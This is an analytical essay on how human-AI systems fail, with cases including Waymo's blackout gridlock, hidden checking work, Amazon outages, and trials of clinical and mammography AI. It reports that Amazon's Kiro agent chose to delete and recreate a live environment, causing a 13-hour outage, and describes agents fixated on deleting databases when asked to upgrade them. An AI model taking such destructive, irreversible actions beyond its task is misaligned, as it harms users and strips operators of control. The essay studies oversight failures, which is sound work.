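Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is difficult to test because he defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility and graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness. Anyone can therefore call a system brittle once it has collapsed. The risk of saturation is a more useful measure because a team could estimate it before a collapse. But the estimate requires a forecast of demands, and the theory is mainly about events that nobody forecasts. A team can still measure part of the risk, such as how much unused time it has on an ordinary day and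 how long it would take to get help. The theory would gain support if teams with more unused time and quicker access to help recovered faster from the same disturbance.

Woods and Branlat describe three ways adaptation breaks down in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*. People may exhaust their capacity to respond, work at cross-purposes, or keep habits that no longer fit.

### Exhausted capacity: robotaxis in a blackout

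On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The failure affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

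The cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as four-way stops. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. A team of people called fleet response answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

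On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars run into puzzling situations at different times, so their confirmation requests are spread out. During the blackout, many cars sent the same request at once. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on streets already overwhelmed. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars pull over and return to their depots in waves.

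Woods and Branlat call this pattern *decompensation*, in which trouble grows faster than people can respond. The code reviewer's queue works the same way, except that waiting code changes do not harm each other. A stopped taxi blocks the road, so a backlog of taxis could make itself worse if the jams led other cars to ask for help. Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or delays, so outsiders cannot tell how close the team had been to its limit on other days.

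Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". This is compatible with decompensation, because stopping to request guidance is sensible for a single car in an unclear situation, and the trouble came from many cars doing it at once. But Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock. The dark signals had disrupted all traffic, and police officers had to direct vehicles by hand.

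The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, so Waymo had little warning from its own record. Its main remedy is to give the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of confirmation requests in the next blackout, but it may help much less if a flood or an earthquake leads the cars to request confirmation about something else. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

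Fire services have long dealt with this problem by having incident commanders keep crews in reserve and try to avoid committing everyone at once. Woods concludes from their experience that a commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain has waited too long. A robotaxi operator could apply this lesson by withdrawing some cars when the first traffic lights fail, before the queue of questions starts to grow.

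### Groups working at cross-purposes

When two fire crews spray water into a building from opposite sides, each can drive heat and smoke towards the other. Each crew is doing its job properly, but together they make the fire more dangerous. Woods and Branlat call this behaviour locally adaptive but globally maladaptive.

Hospitals have a slower version of the same problem. In a study that Woods cites, Stephens and colleagues examined patients who remain in the emergency department after a doctor has decided to admit them. A nearly full ward has good reason to delay taking another patient, because it needs some room for its own emergencies. But the patient then occupies a bed that the emergency department may need for the next ambulance, so the ward protects its own spare capacity by using up the emergency department's.

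An AI tool can create a conflict like this if it speeds up one group's work and leaves another group to deal with the results. The software company's target rewarded merged changes, so a developer who used AI to submit twice as many was doing what the company had asked. A reviewer with twice as many to look at could sensibly approve more of them without comment. Neither was in a position to decide how much human checking the company needed. He and colleagues point out that the count of merged changes recorded the faster output but not the loss of human review.

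It's harder to say whether the result was maladaptive for the company as a whole. Many developers also review, so the two groups overlap, and the known measures of quality did not decline. If the AI reviewers catch as many faults as the people did, the company may be better off overall. In this case, groups passed work to each other under a target that counted only one side of it, but the harm is still conjecture.

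The San Francisco blackout is an example involving machines rather than groups. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars and the remote staff treat each vehicle as a separate problem. An employee who answered the cars' questions in order might spend several minutes helping one that could not move until the car in front had gone.

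### Outdated habits and updated tools

The third breakdown happens when people or organisations keep using a strategy that worked before conditions changed. Woods and Branlat attribute this to relying too much on past success. An update to an AI tool can change conditions overnight, and users may be unable to tell from the screen.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied how updating an AI tool can lead to worse results even when the tool itself improves. People who work with an AI tool learn where it tends to be wrong and check those cases themselves. An update may make the tool more accurate overall but introduce mistakes in cases where users have learned to trust it.

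Suppose a tool classifies 100 insurance claims and gets only the 20 handwritten ones wrong. The staff know this, so they classify the handwritten claims themselves and accept the tool's answers for the rest. If they make no mistakes, all 100 claims are classified correctly. A new version of the tool gets only 10 claims wrong, but all 10 are typed. Staff who keep to their habit now spend time on 20 handwritten claims that the tool would have classified correctly, and they accept 10 wrong answers. The team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, even though the tool's has risen from 80% to 90%.

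Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version got 80 claims right and the new version gets 70 of those right, so its compatibility is 87.5%. If its 10 remaining mistakes had all been among the handwritten claims, its compatibility would have been 100%, and the staff's old habit would still have protected them.

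In the researchers' online experiments, people learned when a simulated adviser was likely to be wrong, and an update that made it more accurate but less compatible could reduce the team's performance. In tasks predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the researchers found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a training penalty for each mistake that the old version would not have made. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but may reduce its accuracy.

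The experiments used simple classifiers, whose mistakes fell into patterns that people could learn. A language model's mistakes are more varied, and users may never learn to predict them as well. If so, an update would disrupt users' habits less, but only because those habits had protected them less from the model's mistakes.

Updates are now frequent enough that the problem is worth studying again. Developers at the company that He and colleagues followed switched their main coding tool, and three major new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. The researchers could not separate the effects of these releases from the general growth in AI use, so the study does not show whether any of them left developers unprepared. Models can differ greatly, as Shin's chest-scan experiment showed. A doctor used to a model that reports dangerous findings unprompted might not realise that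 she had to ask a new model for them.

Habits can also be too cautious. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and now says it is adjusting them to its current scale. Answering the checks took people little time when the fleet was small, but much more as it grew. The blackout therefore fits two of the three patterns, because an old precaution helped exhaust the capacity of the people answering. The patterns describe what went wrong better than they predict which kind of breakdown will come next.

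Developers may be building up similar precautions in the instruction files they write for coding agents. A rule that compensated for a weakness in last year's model can stay in the file long after the weakness is gone, and the developer may still spend time on the extra checks it requires.

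## Why adaptations stay hidden and failures are blamed on individuals

In the last step of Woods and Dekker's sequence, reviewers who cannot see how workers have adapted to a tool blame its failures on human error. This can happen when managers overlook the work that keeps the tool usable and investigators later look for the person who let a failure through.

### Catches that nobody records

An AI assistant at CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, once wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. David Loker, its vice president of AI, told Fortune (2026) that the code might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the database. CodeRabbit didn't release it, so there was no outage to investigate. Outsiders know about the faulty code only because Loker, whose company benefits from worries about AI code, described it to a journalist.

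Most organisations count failures, and a prevented failure doesn't add to the count. A reviewer who corrects a fault may leave a comment or a second version of the code. But a reviewer who reads ten changes carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves all ten without reading them.

Workers may also have reasons to keep quiet. A nurse who admits to scanning a bar code taped to a doorjamb risks a reprimand, as does a developer who admits to turning on automatic approval against company rules. Even workers who break no rules may not want to tell a manager who is keen on the tool that they rewrite most of its output. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's managers set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, the company's coding agent, and tracked adoption closely. A developer who tried the agent once in a week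 and threw away the result would presumably have counted towards the goal.

Suppose a team answers 100 customer letters a week, and each takes 12 minutes to write, for a total of 20 hours. An AI tool now drafts all of them in seconds. The staff spend 4 minutes checking each draft and rewrite 15 of them from scratch, which takes 9 hours and 40 minutes altogether. The tool saves the team a little over 10 hours a week, but a manager who sees only the drafting time will think it saves 20.

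If the manager then gives the team 20 hours of other work, the staff will be almost 10 hours short. The checks are the easiest thing to drop, because 85 of every 100 drafts were fine. The manager will see the same number of letters go out and may conclude the estimate was right.

### How much time checking takes

The press has called this work "botsitting" (Hale, 2026, *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*). A Workday survey of 3,200 leaders and employees gives a rough idea of how much time it takes. According to IT Brew's *AI rework is a nagging problem, even as technology booms*, Workday reported in January 2026 that rework used up around 37% of the time AI saved. Someone who saved five hours a week would therefore lose almost two of them.

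Workday sells personnel and finance software that includes AI, and the survey was its own research. This could bias the figure either way, since Workday may want rework to look small, or to look like a problem that better software would solve. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without the tool. Rework is only part of the burden, because a person can spend an hour checking a draft that needs no correction.

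Computer records don't depend on workers' memories, but they can't easily show whether an employee with a document open was writing it or looking for an AI tool's mistakes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their focused, uninterrupted time fell by 9%. The fall is worrying because careful checking needs that kind of time, but other changes at work may have contributed to it.

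An employer could get a more accurate figure by asking staff to log their checking separately for a few weeks, including the checks that found nothing. Staff would have to trust that a high total would not count against them.

### Why the investigator finds someone who should have checked

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about little-known historical events. Those he told an outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Cook applies this to accidents in his 1998 essay, arguing that warning signs look much clearer to an investigator than they did to the people at work.

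Suppose a reviewer receives 40 code changes in a day and has three hours to review them. A careful review takes ten minutes, so she reviews 18 carefully and skims the other 22. One of the changes she skimmed causes an outage. An investigator opens that change, finds the fault in ten minutes and concludes that the reviewer should have found it too. But she could have reviewed it carefully only by skimming another change instead, because careful reviews of all 40 would have taken nearly seven hours.

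The investigator also knows what kind of fault to look for. Testing a refund would have exposed one of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. That test seems obvious once customers have complained about missing refunds, but beforehand it was one of many that a programmer might have tried.

The reviewer looks even worse because the faults she catches aren't recorded. If she caught 59 of the last 60 faults, the incident reports will include only the one she missed.

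### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the study of the Sepsis Watch nurses, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person taking the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

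JOLT Digest, a publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, applies the idea to people who monitor AI, and also uses the term "liability sponge". It illustrates the difficulty of monitoring with the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182. By its account, the autothrottle malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to a reliable system, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disconnected, they were too disengaged to recover. The article argues that a law cannot make people intervene when automation has left them least able to.

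The term applies only if the person had little control and also took most of the blame. A pilot who ignored a warning despite having clear instruments, good training and enough time would be responsible. To apply the term, one therefore has to know both that a company blamed an employee and what the employee could have done, and companies seldom publish the latter.

### Amazon's cloud outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable"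 and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and the company said the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was in mainland China, according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*.

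Amazon also said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that there had been a second event, but elsewhere within Amazon.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the change. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to repair it.

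Amazon's own security staff know that agents can behave like this. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports an interview with *The Register* in which Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described agents that become fixated on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. He said that explaining to the agent why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it.

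"User error" attributes the failure to the nearest person, as Elish would expect. But Amazon did not say whether the person who ran Kiro had also set the permissions or had reason to suspect they were too broad. Its remedy went beyond that person, making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon did not publicly name anyone, and there is no report that it punished anyone.

### The outages at Amazon's shop

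The next outages affected far more customers. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report about internal documents, says that on 2 March 2026 Amazon's website showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A second outage on 5 March lasted about six hours and led to 6.3 million lost orders. Shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to the Financial Times, the website had four high-severity incidents in one week.

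Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* adds that the note's contributing factors included "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Roytburg reports that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, and that the Financial Times had seen both versions. Whoever deleted it may have been hiding an embarrassing cause or correcting a claim that the evidence didn't support.

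Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

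The newspaper had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives both accounts, but Futurism repeated the report without the denial.

Amazon did tighten its rules in another way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 critical retail systems, based on internal documents. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and follow automated reliability checks. NDTV reported that two people had to review each change. These rules seem to have applied whether or not engineers had used AI. That could explain part of the contradiction, because engineers using AI would have needed more approvals even if no rule singled out AI.

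The evidence that AI caused the outages is weaker than many headlines implied. Business Insider's documents connected the 2 March outage partly to Amazon's AI assistant, Q, so that may be the incident with the wiki. They attributed the much larger outage on 5 March to a change that someone released without using the formal documentation and approval process. No published account connects that change to AI.

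But Amazon's claim that the wiki incident was unrelated to AI is hard to accept, because the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. An engineer who opened the wiki page directly might have noticed how old it was, but the tool's answer may not have shown the date. "User error" describes only the engineer's decision to act on the advice. It leaves out at least three other failures: the page was out of date, the tool passed on its contents as advice, and the systems let one mistake spread. Amazon did also blame its own systems, so the engineer did not take all of the blame, and the case only partly fits Elish's idea.

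Both sides had reasons to favor their own account. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. The newspaper's sources included engineers at Amazon, which had cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and some of these engineers said the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that the job cuts were responsible.

### When it is fair to blame a person

Some people are careless, and investigators who could blame only the system would miss that. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, could have looked up the cases ChatGPT gave him in a legal database, and checking citations was part of his job. If lawyers faced no penalty for skipping an easy check, more of them would probably skip it, and the mistakes would harm their clients and the courts.

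Brandwine defends individual responsibility for AI agents on similar grounds. If his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he says, "that's still my responsibility." Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named person. Hembree says this should make people think carefully about how they deploy agents.

But Brandwine also thinks that people are bad at approving an agent's actions repeatedly. At first they do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." If he is right, the threat of punishment will do little to prevent a lapse on the three-hundredth approval, because people don't decide to stop paying attention. He therefore prefers narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and complete records to human approval of each step. Hembree points out that Amazon would also profit from this, since a human check on every action would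 slow down the agents it sells.

Under Brandwine's approach, a person answers for how she sets up the agent instead of for each thing it does. This is fair if she chose its permissions and could have decided not to use it, but less fair if another team set the permissions and her managers expected her to use the agent every week. Amazon may have eased the pressure to use AI. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

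Punishment can also make the problem worse. If a hospital disciplines every nurse who carries a ring of bar codes, some will stop, but others will hide the ring, and the hospital may not find out that the wristbands don't scan. Penalties do the most good when the check was easy and the person knew it was necessary. If the check was impossible, people mostly learn to hide that they didn't do it.

### Telling carelessness from an impossible duty

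An investigator can begin by calculating how much time the person had for each task. The reviewer with 40 changes and three hours had four and a half minutes for each, less than half of what a careful review takes. Whoever assigned the work gave her more than she could review carefully. If she had received four changes that day and approved the faulty one without opening it, lack of time would not excuse her.

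Some faults are also hard to find even in an unhurried review. To measure this, the investigator could hide the faulty change among ordinary ones and give them to ten colleagues who have experience similar to the reviewer's, get the same amount of time and don't know about the outage. If six miss the fault, the reviewer's failure to spot it is poor evidence of carelessness. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects even though they usually tried to check. The ten colleagues would probably look harder than usual if they knew it was a test, so the result would, if anything, understate how easy the fault was to miss.

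This comparison is less useful if the whole team has stopped checking properly, because her colleagues will miss the fault too and the investigator will excuse them all. The investigator should therefore also look at days when nothing went wrong. For the Amazon outage of 5 March, that would mean finding out how many other changes had skipped the formal approval process that month. If there were none, it makes sense to ask why this engineer skipped it. If there were hundreds, the process had stopped working long before the outage, and the people who ran it had either not noticed or not acted.

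The wiki incident raises different questions. Did the tool show which page its advice came from, and was that page dated? Did other engineers routinely follow the tool's advice without opening the source? Could the engineer have tried the change on a small part of the website first? An engineer who had an obvious warning and an easy way to test the change was careless, but one who had neither was working with the information the company had provided.

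An overloaded reviewer can still be careless, so the investigator should also ask how she used her time. She could examine only 18 of the 40 changes properly. If she chose changes that affected payments and skimmed those that affected page layout, she did the job about as well as anyone could, even if the fault was in the layout.

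## Whether more capable AI removes the problem

A better AI tool would have prevented several of the failures described so far. A tool that checked the age of its sources would not have given Amazon's engineer outdated advice, and a doctor would not have to ask about a collapsed lung if every model reported one unprompted. AI is improving quickly, so the whole problem might fade.

People who expect more capable AI to remove the problem may mean that a tool can make work safer overall even if it adds some failures, that tools will become so reliable that people rarely have to recover when the tools fail, or that AI will notice failures and recover from them itself. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true of a tool when the others are not.

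### Safer overall, despite new failures

A list of the failures an AI tool adds is one-sided unless it also counts the failures the tool removes. Similarly, seat belts occasionally trap people in burning cars, but hardly anyone thinks cars were safer without them.

The MASAI trial in Sweden did this kind of accounting for breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, an AI tool marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or the usual one.

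*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. This rate is a good measure of overall safety because it counts cancers that the AI and the radiologists together missed, whatever the reason.

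There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both cases. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports that an earlier analysis found AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

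The higher detection rate is less impressive than it looks because most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within the two years without AI. The published percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a more dangerous stage, and others might never have caused symptoms.

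The tool also created a new way to miss a cancer, because a mammogram with a mistakenly low score got one reader instead of two. But the total number of interval cancers includes any that radiologists missed for this reason, and it was still within the allowed margin, so the objection holds for this tool. The trial does not show whether radiologists would read as well without AI after years of using it, or whether clinics would keep any of the hours it saved.

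### A safety net that clinicians had to learn to use

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes each time she moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up flags a serious problem that she must acknowledge before continuing. She still makes every decision. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician named Njeri says the tool alerted her to a child's heart condition that she would otherwise have missed.

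Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the officers at each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors, who did not know which officers had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. During the main part of the study, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

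Penda had to work for this result. Officers had to click a button to open an earlier version of the tool. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored its advice when it was right. The new version ran automatically, but in its first month, officers who saw its red alerts left almost as many of the problems uncorrected as officers who did not. Penda could compare the two groups because it ran the tool in "shadow mode" for the second group, recording the alerts without showing them.

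Penda then visited every clinic and found that the answers often came too late. It rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average, and adjusted alerts that called for tests its clinics could not do. It appointed enthusiastic officers to help their colleagues, coached individuals and told each officer how they ranked. Some officers had been writing their notes so late that the patient might already have collected the medicine, so they had to start writing them during the visit. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards. Penda made several of these changes at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

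OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. The doctors rated care from written records, so an officer who wrote better notes could appear to be giving better care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the effect on patients. The researchers followed 9,347 patients of 103 Penda officers for 14 days in 2025. Officers with AI again recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured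 the tool, but the range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The tool may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

The officers may have missed some of the benefit by not taking the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases.

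This is almost the opposite of the nursing experiment, in which people followed misleading predictions. The difference may be that Penda's officers had already written down their own view when the tool responded, whereas the nursing students saw the prediction along with the patient's data. If so, the same model could be safer as a checker than as an adviser, although it might also be easier to ignore. Neither study tested this.

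The Penda results are also slight evidence against the fear that tools erode skill. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Officers may have learned better medicine or what to write to avoid an alert. Penda would have to switch the tool off for a while to find out how well they work without it.

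Neither study found that the tool's advice had seriously harmed anyone, but both were too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group suffered such harm, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,560. At the upper end, that would be roughly 250 patients across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. A trial of this size can detect a fall in frequent, minor failures and still miss the rare, much larger ones that Cook warned about.

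### Automation so reliable that nobody has to step in

Airliners are the obvious place to test whether more reliable technology can remove the need for people to recover from failures. Over the past few decades, automation has taken over more of the flying and accident rates have fallen. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the US aviation regulator, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) attribute much of this improvement to technology and better procedures. But trained pilots were on board throughout, so the accident record reflects the safety of automation and crews together. The safety of automation alone has to be estimated from the occasions when crews stepped in.

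On one of these occasions, 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart over the American Midwest. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had considered this so unlikely that nobody had written a procedure for it. The crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, found they could steer a little by giving one engine more power than the other. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived.

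Other pilots later tried to repeat this in a simulator. US investigators concluded that pilots could not successfully land an aircraft in that state on a runway or train for the manoeuvre. The crew must have relied on their general understanding of how an aircraft flies. An airline that kept pilots only to carry out a list of emergency drills could lose that understanding without noticing.

Sarter and colleagues studied 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They expect airlines will still need pilots to handle four kinds of trouble: severe structural damage, hidden software faults, problems nobody foresaw, and floods of alerts from closely connected systems. Better engineering should make some of these rarer, but more automation could make software faults and floods of alerts more common.

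Pilots also make small adjustments on ordinary flights. According to research that Sarter and colleagues cite, only 12% of flights exactly follow the path and altitudes set by one common type of arrival procedure. In another study, pilots estimated that they needed to adjust about half of such arrivals at Charlotte airport in North Carolina. Actual flights therefore often differ from the written procedure, but this is weak evidence that pilots are preventing accidents. Air traffic controllers request many of the changes, and some flights would have landed safely without them, only later or less efficiently.

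Simulator studies suggest that smaller crews catch fewer problems. In one test, the airspeed readings became unreliable and a warning light came on. Among normal two-pilot crews, 67% noticed the light before a more obvious alarm went off, compared with 56% of reduced crews, in which one pilot may be resting, and 33% of pilots flying alone. In another experiment, a lone pilot crash-landed after failing to lower the wheels, while in two-pilot crews the second pilot caught similar mistakes. Sarter and colleagues point out that these experiments used existing systems, so a more advanced automated co-pilot might do better.

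They also doubt that machines will soon take over what they call knowledge-based performance, which is working out a solution to a new problem instead of using a practised skill or a known rule. Like Fitts's list, this part of their argument assigns one kind of thinking to people because machines are bad at it. It holds up less well now that AI systems can reason through many unfamiliar problems, though it would take a simulator test to find out whether one could have steered Flight 232.

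Pilots prevent some crashes but cause others, so even perfect reasoning on their part would not prove that they should stay. Suppose that in every 10 million flights, the automation has 20 failures that would destroy the aircraft without intervention. Crews save 18 of those aircraft but cause 3 crashes that the automation would have avoided. Removing the crews would prevent 3 crashes and add 18. If the automation became ten times as reliable, crews would save about 2 aircraft and still cause 3 crashes, so passengers would be slightly safer without them.

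These numbers are invented, but they show that the objection could be right for some future aircraft. An airline would first need to know how often crews save an aircraft, and a falling accident rate does not measure that. Sarter and colleagues complain that accident statistics count pilots' mistakes but leave out what they did right. Their own 14 cases are biased the other way, because they chose accidents in which the crew had done well.

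### AI that does the noticing and recovering

If people stay mainly to notice failures and recover from them, a sufficiently capable AI could take over both tasks. AI already notices some failures. In Shin's small test, a second model recovered the findings the first had left out, and AI tools reviewed most of the code changes at the company He and colleagues studied. AI Consult is the best-tested example in everyday work, although it checks people rather than other AI systems.

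Korom and colleagues also tested AI as a judge of the finished work by having two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the same kinds of errors that the doctors rated. On a five-point scale for the patient's history and examination, GPT-4.1 and a doctor came within one point of each other 87% of the time, compared with 78% for two doctors. But the tool reduced treatment errors by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1, and by 12.7% according to the doctors' ratings.

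The doctors' figure might be too low, because they often disagreed, and inconsistent ratings make a real difference look smaller. Or the AI figure might be too high, because the tool and both AI judges came from the same company. They may favour similar kinds of record, and the tool may have steered officers towards those. The trial's results for patients give no particular reason to prefer the higher figure. If AI judges do favour work that a related model has influenced, a company that relies on them will overestimate how safe its tools are.

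Shared blind spots would limit AI reviewers in the same way. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 code changes, 40 of which are faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults it is able to recognize. If it can recognize all of them, 4 get through. But if it can't recognize half of them because it shares the tool's misunderstanding of the requirements, it misses those 20 and 2 of the others, so 22 get through. A second reviewer with the same misunderstanding would reduce that only to about 20, while a person or an unrelated model that caught just half of the faults would reduce it to about 11.

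Recovering is harder to hand over to AI than reviewing, because the AI has to act on a system that is already failing. The outage tools Hochstein described only advised engineers, who made the decisions. More general evidence about how long AI agents can work alone comes from their use in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". Such a system works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

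However, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. If 80 out of 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40 did so without help. Some of the assisted tasks might have succeeded anyway, since an intervention can be anything from a small hint to a rescue. But an organisation that planned its staffing around all 80 would be counting work that people had helped to finish.

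The figure is also weak evidence of whether the agents could deal with an outage. An engineer may have thousands of users waiting and a system that gets worse with each restart, whereas a researcher can usually stop a failing experiment and try again the next day. But an outage often has a clear sign of success, such as the service responding again, which many research tasks lack. Agents might therefore learn to handle common outages fairly soon and leave the unusual ones to people, who would then have harder cases and less practice, as Bainbridge described.

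People who hand the job of noticing failures to AI also have to monitor the AI. One theme Woods draws from the study of 18 aviation events is that people need new ways to see what is going on when they monitor automation that monitors other automation. If an AI reviewer approves an AI agent's repair, the engineer on call has to judge whether both identified the fault correctly. An AI reviewer can still be useful when the engineer can't fully check its work, just as auditors are useful to managers who can't fully check theirs. But managers can usually choose an auditor who didn't train with the accountant, while an AI reviewer may have had much the same training as the agent it reviews.

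### More capability, larger consequences

Woods would still worry if AI tools made far fewer mistakes, because he expects people to give more capable machines more authority. He warns that "more capabilities mean larger consequences when software agents misbehave." A chatbot can only recommend deleting the wrong database, while an agent with permission to delete databases can cause an outage before anyone reads its explanation.

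The total harm depends on how often a tool goes wrong and how much damage it does each time. If a new agent makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one but each does 20 times as much damage, the total harm doubles. If each does only 5 times as much damage, the total halves. Woods warns of a danger but gives no figures for either quantity, so he doesn't show that it outweighs the gain in reliability.

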